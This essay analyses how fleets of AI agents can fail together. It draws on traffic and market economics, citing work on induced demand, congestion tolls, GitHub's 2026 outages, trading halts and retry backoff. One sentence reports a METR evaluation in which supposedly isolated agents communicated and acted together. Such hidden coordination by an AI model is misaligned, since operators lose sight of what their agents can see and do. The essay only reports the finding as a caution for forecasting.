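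Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied agents deciding whether to share a political post. They told a single agent, running on the small model Mistral 7B, that m of the k accounts it followed had shared the post. For each combination of m and k, they asked the agent 200 times whether it would share the post and recorded how often it agreed as f(m, k).

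In the group simulations, an agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares the post. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

For example, if an agent shares with probability 0.1 after one contact, 0.2 after two and 0.4 after three, the chance that it has shared after the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%. Standard equations give the final size of the cascade from these probabilities and the number of contacts each agent has.

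Baumann and Starnini compared these predictions with full simulations of 1,000 language-model agents on three kinds of network. The predictions were generally close, including for the tipping point, the fraction of agents that must share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network. For two of the four posts, the simulated cascades started slightly earlier than predicted.

An agent's chance of sharing a post depended on how many accounts it followed, as well as on the fraction of them that had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based only on the fraction could therefore be badly wrong. On one sparse network, they completely failed to predict the spread of a post about gun rights from 1.6% of agents to about 73%.

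This could let an operator find a tipping point before release without running the whole fleet. Once the operator has the measurements, it can try different networks and starting conditions without calling the model again. In principle, the same approach could work for Pigou's tools, by measuring how often an agent picks the new tool when told that 100, 500 or 900 others are using it.

It takes a lot of computation, though, since Baumann and Starnini needed about two million calls for each post. Their agents were also unusually easy to predict, because they had no memory and no information about the others except the count. An agent with a memory or a long prior conversation could respond differently to the same count.

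Predicting individual agents more accurately may not improve forecasts of the group. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) fitted simple statistical models to more than 9,000 recorded runs in which 32 agents influenced one another's opinions. Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of its next opinion in all 16 settings. It improved group forecasts less consistently, because a group forecast builds each round on its own earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate.

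Itkin also gives an upper limit on the error in a group forecast. For a given error per agent and round, the limit grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of agents. If the limit is 5% for ten agents, it is at least 50% for a thousand agents over the same number of rounds. The actual error may be much smaller, but an operator would have to run some groups to measure it.

Any such forecast also depends on the operator knowing what the agents can see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an evaluation in which many supposedly isolated agents communicated and acted together.

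## Does added capacity relieve congestion or fill up?

In Braess's network, 18 agents make 18 trips whether or not the operator builds the bridge, and only their routes change. On real roads and in computing services, the number of trips or jobs can change too. If waits get shorter, people make journeys they would otherwise have skipped, and agents start jobs that would not have been worth the delay. This extra use is called induced demand, and it can use up new capacity even on a single road with no alternative routes.

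The economist Anthony Downs described three sources of new rush-hour traffic on a widened highway: drivers who used to take other roads, drivers who used to travel earlier or later to avoid the rush, and people who used to take public transport. Over several years, people may also move further from work, and firms may send more goods by road. Drivers who only change roads or hours aren't adding any driving, so a count of rush-hour cars on the widened road will overstate how much traffic the expansion created.

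### A 10% expansion

Economists measure induced demand by its elasticity, the percentage by which traffic grows for each 1% of added capacity. The table shows what happens when a city adds 10% more lanes, assuming delay rises with the fourth power of traffic per lane.

| Elasticity | Traffic | Traffic per lane | Delay per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −9.1% | −32% |
| 0.5 | +4.9% | −4.7% | −17% |
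| 0.8 | +7.9% | −1.9% | −7% |
| 1 | +10% | no change | no change |
| 1.3 | +13.2% | +2.9% | +12% |

With an elasticity of 1, each trip has the same delay as before. There are 10% more trips, so the total time lost to congestion rises by 10%.

The elasticity depends on how strongly users respond to waiting and how steeply the wait rises with load. Suppose a 1% shorter wait leads to ε% more trips, and a 1% lower load per unit of capacity makes the wait b% shorter. If capacity grows by 1% and traffic by e%, the load per unit falls by (1 − e)%. The wait then falls by b(1 − e)%, which leads to εb(1 − e)% more trips. That has to equal e, so

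e = εb / (1 + εb).

If b is 4 and ε is 0.25, the elasticity is 0.5. If b is 20 and users are equally sensitive to waiting, it is 0.83. Waits rise very steeply when a computing service runs close to its limit, so added capacity may fill up even if users are fairly patient.

The formula never gives an elasticity above 1. When users respond only to the wait, induced demand can use up nearly all the benefit of an expansion, but it can't leave them waiting longer than before.

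### Evidence from roads

Cities with more roads have more traffic, but that doesn't show that roads create traffic, because planners build where they expect people to drive. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, therefore looked for differences in road capacity that had nothing to do with recent traffic. They used a 1947 plan for the US interstate highways, a map of railways from 1898 and the routes of expeditions from the first half of the nineteenth century. All three help to predict how many lanes of interstate a metropolitan area has today, but none of them was based on modern commuting.

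Using only the differences in roads that these old maps predict, Duranton and Turner estimated an elasticity of 1.03 for interstates, so traffic grew about as fast as the roads did. The method assumes that the old routes affect today's driving only through today's roads. That could be wrong if, for example, a railway also determined where industry grew, although they adjusted for population and geography.

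The extra driving came from existing residents, commercial traffic and people moving to the area. Little of it came from drivers switching from other kinds of road. In a 2009 working paper, Duranton and Turner also found that a city's demand for travel is "very elastic". In the formula above, this corresponds to a large ε and an elasticity close to 1.

Researchers have found similar results outside the United States. Hsu and Zhang (2014) reported elasticities of 1.24 to 1.34 for Japanese expressways. They suggested that the figure exceeds 1 because new expressways connect places that had none, which gives people more reasons to drive. Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2022) studied 545 European cities and found that new highways did not relieve congestion in the long run, though the effect was considerably smaller in cities that charged for road use.

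Research on California shows how the effect builds up over time. Hansen and Huang (1997) compared counties and metropolitan areas over many years. Cervero and Hansen (2002) jointly estimated how roads affect traffic and how traffic affects road building, and found effects in both directions. Cervero (2003) followed individual freeway projects and separated the effect of faster travel from the effect of growth in the surrounding area.

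| Study | Area | Short-run elasticity | Longer-run elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Huang | California counties | 0.2 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Hansen and Huang | California metropolitan areas | – | 0.9 |
| Cervero and Hansen | California counties | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Cervero | California freeway projects | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Duranton and Turner | US metropolitan areas | – | 1.03 |
| Hsu and Zhang | Japanese cities | – | 1.24–1.34 |

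The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. The CGO policy paper *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion?* uses "induced travel" for the whole increase in distance driven and treats it as a broader measure than induced demand. Even so, most of the longer-run estimates are above 0.5. Every study with both short-run and longer-run figures found a larger effect in the longer run, so a road that flows freely a year after it opens may be congested ten years later.

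Fleets of AI agents might adjust much faster. A household may take years to move to a suburb, but an operator can start another hundred agents in minutes if it has the budget and enough work for them.

### The Downs–Thomson paradox

Widening a road can slow every traveller down if it draws passengers away from a service that improves as more people use it. This is called the Downs–Thomson paradox, after Downs and the transport researcher John Michael Thomson.

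Suppose 10,000 commuters choose between a road and a railway. With x thousand drivers, the road takes 10 + 11x minutes. The railway runs more trains when it has more passengers, which shortens the wait at the station. The train trip, including the wait, takes 90 minutes minus 5 minutes for every thousand passengers. With 5,000 people on each, both trips take 65 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

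The city then adds 10% to the road's capacity, so driving takes 10 + 10x minutes. With 5,000 drivers it would now take 60 minutes, so some train passengers switch to driving. As they leave, the railway cuts its service and train journeys get longer, so still more people drive. The system settles at 6,000 drivers and 4,000 train passengers, and everyone's journey takes 70 minutes.

If the train had always taken 65 minutes, only another 500 people would have switched, and everyone's trip would still take 65 minutes. The loss therefore comes from the train getting slower as passengers leave. This is also why two parallel routes can produce the loss even though they can't produce Braess's paradox. Milchtaich's proof that they can't produce the paradox assumes that a route never gets slower when people leave it.

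The transport researcher Martin Mogridge argued in 1990 that London fitted this pattern. Downs thought road and rail speeds were linked only where the vast majority of peak commuters used rapid transit on separate tracks or lanes. Central London met that condition, since about 85% of its morning commuters used public transport in 2001 and only 11% drove. Most US cities are very different, and if the theory applied there, better public transport should reduce driving, but Duranton and Turner found no evidence that it does.

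A fleet could have the same problem with a cache, which stores answers to earlier requests so that agents don't have to wait for new ones. The more agents use it, the more answers it holds. If an operator speeds up the direct service and agents abandon the cache, the cache may hold too few answers to be useful, and the direct service then has to handle all the requests.

### Are the extra trips worth anything?

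Added capacity can be worthwhile even if congestion stays the same, though critics of road building often treat unchanged congestion as proof that an expansion failed. People make the extra trips because they want to go somewhere, and an operator runs extra jobs because it wants the results. Similarly, a hospital that adds beds and fills them all has not wasted its money.

An example shows how far this objection goes. Suppose a free service can run 1,000 jobs an hour, and waiting costs the owner of each job 1 cent a minute. The most valuable job is worth 30 cents, and the values fall steadily to 20 cents for the 1,000th job and 19 cents for the 1,100th. The queue grows until the wait is 20 minutes, because a wait that long costs 20 cents and the remaining jobs are all worth less.

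If the operator expands the service to 1,100 jobs an hour, it fills up again and the wait is 19 minutes. The 100 extra jobs are worth $19.50 in total, but waiting for them costs their owners $19. The other 1,000 jobs each wait a minute less, which saves their owners $10 in total. The expansion therefore has a net benefit of $10.50 an hour, even though the service is still full and the queue is hardly shorter.

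The objection is right that the added capacity is not wasted, but the extra jobs are worth much less than they seem, because their owners lose nearly all of that value waiting in the queue. If every possible job were worth exactly 20 cents, the wait would stay at 20 minutes and the expansion would bring no net benefit.

Expanding a road can also help drivers even if rush-hour speeds don't improve. Drivers who used to leave at six in the morning to avoid traffic may now leave at eight. The road is as slow at eight as it was before the expansion, but more people travel when they want to, and the rush may end sooner.

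### What a price would change

Suppose the operator keeps its original capacity but charges 20 cents a job. The same 1,000 jobs run, but without a queue. Their owners pay 20 cents instead of waiting 20 minutes, so they are no worse off, and the operator collects $200 an hour.

| Charge per job | Jobs per hour | Wait | Owners' net benefit per hour | Operator's income per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
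| none | 1,000 | 20 minutes | $50.00 | – | $50.00 |
| none | 1,100 | 19 minutes | $60.50 | – | $60.50 |
| 20 cents | 1,000 | none | $50.00 | $200.00 | $250.00 |
| 19 cents | 1,100 | none | $60.50 | $209.00 | $269.50 |

The charge does far more good than the expansion. It also raises the expansion's value from $10.50 an hour to $19.50. If the new capacity costs $15 an hour, it is worth building only if the operator charges for it. In their working paper, Duranton and Turner similarly concluded that the US had more roads than would be ideal, given that drivers didn't pay for the congestion they caused.

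A price also helps an operator decide whether to expand. A service with a queue could be full of valuable jobs or jobs that are barely worth running. If jobs still fill the service at 19 cents each, the operator knows one more is worth about 19 cents and can compare that with the cost of handling it.

The charge has to rise and fall with the load, though. At three in the morning, when the service has capacity to spare, a charge of 20 cents would only discourage useful work. Charges also favour owners who can pay over those who can't, which matters more when the users are separate customers than when one company owns the fleet.

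### GitHub's tenfold plan

The closest case with AI agents is GitHub, where programmers and their agents store and share code. In an April update on its availability, GitHub (2026) wrote that it had begun a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its scale at the time. It said the main cause was a change in how people build software, with agent use growing sharply since the second half of December.

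The table shows the growth in commits, which are saved changes to a project's code, and pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the project. The 2025 average comes from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), and the August figure for merged pull requests comes from *Second major outage in the same month*.

| Period | Merged pull requests per month | Commits per month |
|---|---|---|
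| 2025 average | 43 million | – |
| Peak by April 2026 | 90 million | 1.4 billion |
| August 2026 | 130 million | 2.9 billion |

GitHub later reported 7.38 billion commits for September, but it probably counted them differently, since growth alone is unlikely to explain such a jump in one month.

Agents began 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which summarises GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. The total therefore rose from about 108 million to at most 275 million, and agents started a little over half of the additional ones. People also started more, perhaps with help from agents that the count leaves out.

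### The overloads of February and August

GitHub's outage on 9 February began in a database that handled logins and user settings. In a March post, GitHub traced it to several changes that had each seemed harmless. Two popular applications had released updates that accidentally made them read more than ten times as much data from GitHub. On Saturday 7 February, GitHub released a new AI model. To get it to customers quickly, GitHub cut the time before stored user settings needed refreshing from 12 hours to 2, so any entry renewed on expiry needed twelve refreshes a day instead of two.

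Everything worked normally that weekend, when traffic was low. On Monday the usual peak coincided with another model release, while many customers were installing the updated applications. Together these overwhelmed the database. GitHub's availability report for February 2026 adds that the settings change caused many refreshes to happen at once. It lists two incidents that day, which disrupted service for a total of 2 hours and 43 minutes.

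The weekend results had much the same flaw as a one-agent test. The shorter timer was safe at GitHub's Saturday load, but that was little evidence of whether it would be safe on Monday.

The August outages were longer. On 6 August, a routine update briefly took some servers out of use, and the rest were too close to their limits to handle the extra load. That incident lasted almost eleven hours. On 17 August, a new peak in traffic pushed equipment in one data centre past its limits, and a component that should have expanded automatically did not. According to GitHub's availability report for August 2026, logins then slowed or failed across many services, and a bug made some software repeat its requests, which delayed the recovery as in a retry storm. The disruption lasted more than seven and a half hours.

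In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov (2026), called both incidents "capacity failures". He wrote that GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores and installed as much hardware as the power supply of its existing data centres allowed. *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a reply from Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who has written about how Google handles overload. He thinks no system has infinite capacity, so the real fault was that GitHub's system collapsed when demand exceeded capacity, instead of slowing down gracefully.

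Both explanations can be true, because more capacity would have prevented the overload on 17 August, but the same weakness would have reappeared at some higher level of traffic. GitHub moved a third of the jobs in its automation service to spare equipment, which cut the peak use of one group of processors from 98% to 80%. GitHub itself expected this improvement to last for about three months of growth.

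### Charging for agents' work

Many customers paid a fixed subscription for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, so running another agent within the plan's limits cost them nothing extra. Flores, in *GitHub Weekly*, quotes the company as saying it had become common for "a handful of requests" to cost GitHub more than the plan's price. Flores links this to long sessions with several agents working in parallel, such as those the /fleet command starts.

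*GitHub faces scaling issues as AI development surges* reports that GitHub first paused new sign-ups for some plans and then began charging by use. According to GitHub, Copilot use has consumed credits since 1 June. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that, since 28 October, large organisations have also been able to use every Copilot feature without a subscription and pay only for the credits they use.

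These charges give customers a reason to drop jobs that aren't worth their cost. But they work as congestion charges only if the price rises when GitHub is busy. Otherwise, customers have no reason to move work to a quieter hour. A charge for using Copilot also doesn't apply to other companies' agents that send code to GitHub.

Activity on GitHub picked up around June, the month the credits began. Models and tools were improving at the same time, and activity might have grown even faster without the charges, so the increase doesn't mean the charges failed.

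### Congestion, but not yet induced demand

GitHub added capacity, traffic grew, and the service still broke down. This resembles a widened highway filling up, but the comparison may be too simple.

The outages are good evidence of congestion, but they don't show that new capacity caused any of the extra use, because demand surged first and capacity lagged behind. Demand rose largely because agents had become more useful. GitHub was already short of space in its own data centres in October 2025, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. It then paused its move to Microsoft's Azure cloud for about a month after an incident on 21 May, according to its availability report for June 2026.

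GitHub's totals also don't rule out that added capacity led to more use. Some customers may have held back work because GitHub was unreliable, then run more agents as it improved. The totals can't separate this effect from that of better models, for the same reason that a simple comparison of cities can't show whether roads create traffic.

Suppose GitHub gave 10% more capacity to half of its server clusters, chosen at random, and use grew by 29% on those clusters and 20% on the others. Someone who looked only at the expanded clusters would calculate an elasticity of about 2.7. Comparing the two halves gives about 0.8, because it excludes the 20% growth that would have happened anyway. The two halves would need separate users, since customers who moved work between them would distort the result.

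GitHub may soon be able to run such a test. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a design that would let thousands of agents send changes to one project at once. In *GitHub*, a story for the German site ComputerBase, Hüber reports that a new architecture should raise total throughput 35-fold. If GitHub moves projects to the new system in random order, it can compare those already moved with those still waiting. If it moves the busiest projects first, the comparison will be biased in the same way as studies of road building in growing cities.

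The pause after 21 May could also help test whether added capacity creates use, because it delayed new capacity for a reason other than weak demand. If it does, activity during the delay should have grown more slowly on services waiting to move than on similar services that were not. Rival code-hosting services would be another comparison, because better models affect them too.

For any of these tests, GitHub would need to know how long agents waited, how many requests it refused and whether each customer ran more jobs after the wait fell, in addition to the number of commits. To find out whether the extra jobs were worthwhile, it would need to know how many of those jobs customers would still run if they had to pay for the capacity.

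## Which remedies have reduced joint failures?

A charge can ration a crowded service and can also correct agents' choice of route. On Braess's network with 18 agents, the right toll removes the harm caused by the bridge without closing it.

### A toll for Braess's bridge

Each of the network's two congestible links costs an agent 10 times the number of agents on it. An agent that joins y others on such a link pays 10(y + 1) itself and adds 10 to the cost of each of the others. If it took the fixed link instead, it would pay 210 and delay nobody. Joining therefore lowers the fleet's total cost only if

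10(y + 1) + 10y < 210,

which means that y is less than 10. At y = 10 the two choices are equally good, so the best number of agents on each congestible link is 10 or 11. An agent that joins ten others adds 100 to their combined cost, so the toll should be 100.

In principle, each congestible link should have this toll. But a single toll of 100 on the bridge has the same effect on agents' choices, because every agent uses at least one of those links and only agents on the bridge use both.

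With the toll, the fleet can settle with four agents on the bridge and seven on each old route. An agent on the bridge has a travel cost of 220 and pays a toll of 100, for a total of 320. An agent on an old route has a travel cost of 320, so no agent gains by switching. Each agent's total is lower than the 360 with a free bridge but higher than the 300 before the bridge existed. The agents end up better off than before the bridge only if the operator returns the toll revenue. Returning all 400, or about 22 per agent, lowers each agent's cost to about 298.

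The same toll works for a fleet of any size. With ten agents, all of them still cross the bridge, as they should, and closing it would make them worse off. The operator needs to know the cost of each link but not the number of agents.

A toll can only work on agents that respond to it. Carissimo and colleagues think algorithmic drivers may respond to one if they are approximately rational. But the GPT-4o agents that swung between two equal roads were already passing up large savings, so a toll might not have steered them reliably.

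### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, most cars have had to pay $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street during the day. According to the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), 11% fewer vehicles than expected entered between January and October. The MTA, which runs the toll, also reports that vehicles drove 7.1% fewer miles in the zone and that speeds rose by 4.6% from the year before.

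A comparison with the year before can't show how traffic would have changed without New York's toll, so Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare the city with a weighted combination of other large US cities. They estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11% overall, with a gain of 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, perhaps because some drivers returned once they learned that the roads were faster. Induced demand of this kind can use up the whole benefit of a new road, but a toll continues to discourage the extra trips.

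Cook and colleagues found little sign that the toll pushed traffic onto nearby roads. Many people had expected it to, and *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) still warns planners to expect this. On roads where at least 80% of drivers were going to or from the zone or passing through it, speeds rose by 6.4%. Trips entirely outside the zone also became 0.4% to 1.9% faster. There are so many of these trips that their small time savings make up most of the total benefit to drivers.

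The evidence on the toll is mixed. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* estimates that it cut traffic by 40%, far more than official counts indicate, though according to the paper the true figure may be closer to the 20% reported for Stockholm. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found that weekday entries fell a further 3.4% from 2025 to 2026, yet taxi speeds, as measured by the city, fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest on record. The number of private cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while the number of taxis and ride-hail cars, which can pay a smaller charge per trip, rose by 2%.

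I think there is good evidence that the toll reduced driving, and fairly good evidence that it made traffic faster than it would otherwise have been. These results are weaker evidence that a toll would work on Braess's bridge. Carissimo and colleagues point out that road pricing has succeeded mainly by reducing demand, not by moving drivers to more efficient routes, and that it depends on people having public transport to use instead. A fleet that has to run all 18 of its jobs can't reduce demand in this way.

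### Spreading out automatic selling

Charges do little to stop a shared rule from making agents all act at once. Kohli tested remedies for this problem in the simulated market of AI financial advisers, where automatic risk rules caused most of the market-wide selling.

Each trading day, an adviser forms an opinion of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Part of its opinion is common to all AI models, part is specific to its provider's model, and the rest depends on the client. The average correlation between two advisers' opinions is

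(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c)H],

where h is the part of the variation that comes from clients, c is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is the chance that two advisers use the same provider. Kohli set h to 0.4, c to 0.48 and H to 0.66, because one company had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. This gives a correlation of 0.49 and an effective number of about two advisers. Ten equal providers would raise the effective number only to about three, and an unlimited number of providers to 3.5, because the models would still share the common part.

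The simulation takes 33 years of real returns on large US companies and adds the effect of the advisers' trades on share prices. That effect grows with the square root of the orders the market has not yet absorbed, so four times as many unabsorbed sell orders lower prices twice as far. Kohli chose the other settings so that clients' portfolios turned over about once a year, roughly as real households' do. For the baseline, Kohli assumed that advisers manage 5% of the market, because there are no data yet on how much AI advisers trade.

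In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the advisers in the baseline pushed the market down by at least 1.4% to 2%, depending on the set of runs. The table shows how each remedy changed this figure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Remedy | Change in extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% ± 5 |
| More personal advice | +6% ± 3 |
| Large random errors added to opinions | +12% ± 4 |
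| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 |
| A cap on advisers' share of daily trading | −35% ± 4 |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% ± 6 |
| The last three together | −63% ± 4 |
| The last three, ten providers and more personal advice | −62% ± 8 |

Adding random errors made things worse because advisers traded much more, and it cost clients the equivalent of more than 2% a year. Combining spread-out trades, varied settings and a cap had no measurable cost to clients. The first two measures also made the cap almost unnecessary, reducing the share of days on which it restricted trading from 14.6% to 0.7%.

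The best measure depends on the rule that triggers the selling. For rules that trigger selling when prices become more volatile, varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. Volatility comes mostly from news that every adviser sees, and slower trading doesn't change the news. For rules that trigger selling when a client's losses reach a limit, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients already reach their limits at different times because they hold different amounts of shares.

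Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with advisers managing 10% of the market. The combined measures reduced the extra fall the advisers caused from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, although the 2.5 figure is very uncertain.

The cap also requires knowing how much all the advisers are trading, which no single company knows. Kohli suggests that companies combine their totals and reveal only the sum, with random noise added to protect clients' privacy. With ten million clients, a cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact figure. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

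These results come from one simulation and depend on its assumptions. The combination cut extreme selling by 59% to 70% across 14 variations of the model, but all 14 shared the same basic design. The advisers are formulas, not language models, and no other traders try to profit by predicting their trades. A hedge fund that knew the advisers would spread their sales over five days might sell ahead of them.

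### Crowding into single shares

In the table, provider diversity failed as a remedy for market-wide selling. Kohli treats crowding into individual shares as a separate problem and argues that using a wider range of models helps with it.

His results support this only weakly. He measured how much advisers distorted share prices by switching between shares. Having ten equal providers reduced the distortion by 1% when advisers held ordinary opinions and by 5% when they held stronger ones. More personal advice reduced it by 10% and 15% respectively. The combined measures against synchronised trading reduced it by 24% when opinions were ordinary.

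Provider diversity helps much more clearly when only one provider's model goes wrong, as in Kohli's test with false bad news. When the false news reached every provider, having ten of them made no difference, but the measures against synchronised trading roughly halved the fall.

Adding a second model should therefore protect a fleet if the first model fails, but do little to prevent failures caused by a shared timer or threshold.

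### Pausing the market

Automatic selling can lower prices and so trigger more automatic selling. A circuit breaker is meant to interrupt this by pausing trading. After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moved too far, typically 5%, from its average over the previous five minutes. They also revised an older market-wide rule, so that trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

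The effect of a trading pause is hard to measure because pauses happen when prices are already moving sharply. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, addressed this problem by studying Tokyo, where the price limits that trigger pauses are fixed amounts in yen. For example, a 50-yen limit would be 2.5% of a share priced at 2,000 yen but 2% of one priced at 2,500 yen, so the same percentage fall could pause trading in one share and not the other for reasons unrelated to the companies.

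Using these differences, they found that pauses made prices less volatile afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders could still place orders during a pause, and many used the time to offer to buy what others were selling, or sell what others were buying. The benefits were weaker for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a circuit breaker matters most.

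Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, were less favourable about the US rule. They found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders find a new price, but that afterwards prices were more volatile and trading was harder. Hautsch and Horvath compared pauses with similar price movements before the rule existed, so other market changes may have affected the result. In Europe, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, found lower volatility after halts but wider gaps between buying and selling prices.

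### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt might also cause the selling it is meant to stop. A trader who expects the market to halt trading after a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 6%, and if many do so, the market reaches 7% sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hautsch and Horvath found that the US rule changed how people traded in anticipation of a pause.

The Tokyo study provides little evidence on this, because most of the pauses it covered happened when the market opened, before anyone could rush to trade that day.

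The four US market-wide halts of March 2020 are a more direct test. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, reports that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, when the index crossed the 7% limit one second after trading began. Traders had almost no time to rush before those three, so only the fourth halt, early in the afternoon of 18 March, could provide much evidence about the effect.

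It is also unclear how much the halts calmed the market. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written with advisers from large trading firms, the exchanges and their industry regulator concluded that the halts did calm it. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, but it might have fallen further without one. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but the halts supported buying of the shares that had fallen most. Four halts in ten days of the same crisis are too little evidence to determine how much they helped.

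### Waiting a random time before trying again

A pause can trigger another joint failure if all the agents resume at the same moment, as clients do in a retry storm. Engineers usually prevent this by combining exponential backoff, which makes a client wait longer after each failure, with a random delay, often called jitter, and both are necessary.

Suppose a server can do 100 units of work a second and refuses a thousand agents at once. Completing a request takes 1 unit. The table compares refusals that take 0.2 units each, as in the earlier example, with refusals that take none, assuming no other requests arrive.

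| What an agent does after each refusal | Refusals take no work | Each refusal takes 0.2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Waits 1 second every time | All finish in 10 seconds | None ever finish |
| Waits 1, 2, 4, 8… seconds | All finish in 17 minutes | None ever finish |
| Picks a random second from the next 2, 4, 8… | 99% finish within 20 seconds | 96% finish within 20 seconds |

With backoff alone, the agents still arrive together, but less often. If refusing a request takes no work, the server completes 100 requests each time the agents return, then sits idle until they try again. If refusing a request does take work, a thousand simultaneous requests use up all the server's capacity and it completes none.

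With the random delay, about 500 agents return in each of the first two seconds, which is still far too many. Agents that fail again spread their retries over the next four seconds, and those that fail a third time spread theirs over eight. After about seven seconds, roughly 115 requests arrive each second and the server completes 96 of them.

Random delays can also prevent crowding before anything has failed, which is why Claude Code adds delays to scheduled tasks. If a thousand agents' requests were spread over half an hour, about 33 would arrive each minute instead of all at once.

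Random delays can't help if agents send more work than the server can ever finish. They would also do badly when tested on a single agent, because an agent that keeps retrying tends to get served sooner than one that waits.

### Spreading demand in a freight market

Random delays work when any agent can go at any time, but not when agents agree on which supplier is best, as the agents did in the July 2026 study *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. In its simulated market, 50 AI agents each had one load to send every day for 30 days and ranked three of 20 carriers. The highest-ranked carrier with enough space took the load. If all three were full, the load wasn't shipped and the shipper paid a penalty. Carriers raised their prices when they had to turn loads away, and customer ratings accumulated with each delivery.

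On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents had the same first choice of carrier, depending on the run. Within any one set of carriers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the same favourite. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. By the end of the month, their share had fallen to 42% in the same runs. It would have been 18% if agents had chosen at random.

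Limited capacity and prices both pushed agents away from the favourite carrier, so the researchers separated the two effects by making prices respond more slowly. The favourite then lost customers more slowly, but its share by day 30 was about the same, between 15% and 17%. Limited capacity was therefore the main reason agents spread out, while prices determined how quickly they did so. When carriers were full, agents also went to newcomers with no ratings, which gave those newcomers a chance to earn some.

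Ratings made no detectable difference to how concentrated the market became, whether agents saw live ratings, fixed ratings or each carrier's true reliability. But in this simulation a carrier's reliability did not affect whether its loads arrived, so agents were no worse off for choosing an unreliable one. Better ratings might matter more in a real market.

The market corrected itself, but the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units, and the shippers' net benefit halved.

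The researchers then tested three ways to prevent the crowding. Using a mix of the three companies' models lowered the top three carriers' final share from 46% to 41%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Showing agents how popular each carrier was had no clear effect either. Showing them how much space each carrier had left that day lowered the share to 29% and doubled the shippers' net benefit. Most of this gain came from loads that would otherwise not have been shipped, so it was not simply a transfer from carriers.

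This seems to contradict the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, in which agents did worse when they could see how many requests each server had received. Timing probably explains the difference. The server counts came from the previous round, and all the agents saw them at once. The freight market handled loads one at a time and updated the remaining space after each, so an agent that saw an empty carrier could still use it. If all 50 shippers had seen the same morning figures and chosen simultaneously, they might have crowded onto whichever carrier had the most space.

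## What fleet operators, platforms and regulators can do

No shipper in the freight market could have worked out alone how much space each carrier had left, so someone who could see all the bookings had to publish the figures. Other remedies also depend on who can apply them.

An operator chooses its agents' model, instructions and timers, and decides how quickly they get a new tool. A platform, such as GitHub or a stock exchange, runs a resource that many operators' agents share. It can set prices and limits or refuse access, but it sees only what agents do on its own service. If ten banks' agents all sell the same bonds on different platforms, only a regulator, or a body the banks set up together, could see the total.

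### Testing a change on a growing share of the fleet

Testing a new tool on one agent is still a sensible first step, because it takes little effort and shows whether the tool works at all. The operator can then give the tool to growing shares of the fleet, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. At each stage it should measure how the tool affects every agent, including those without it.

Braess's network with 18 agents shows why. Suppose the operator controls access to the bridge, every agent with access uses it, and the others split evenly between the old routes. The last two columns of the table compare travel times with those before the bridge was built.

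| Agents with the bridge | How much less they pay than the others | Change in the others' cost | Change in the fleet's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | +10 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 100 | +20 | −2.2 |
| 6 | 90 | +30 | 0 |
| 12 | 60 | +60 | +20 |
| 18 | – | – | +60 |

An operator that compared agents with and without the bridge would see a large saving at every stage and give the bridge to all 18 agents. Tracking the costs of the agents without the bridge would give an earlier warning, since those costs have already risen when only two agents have it.

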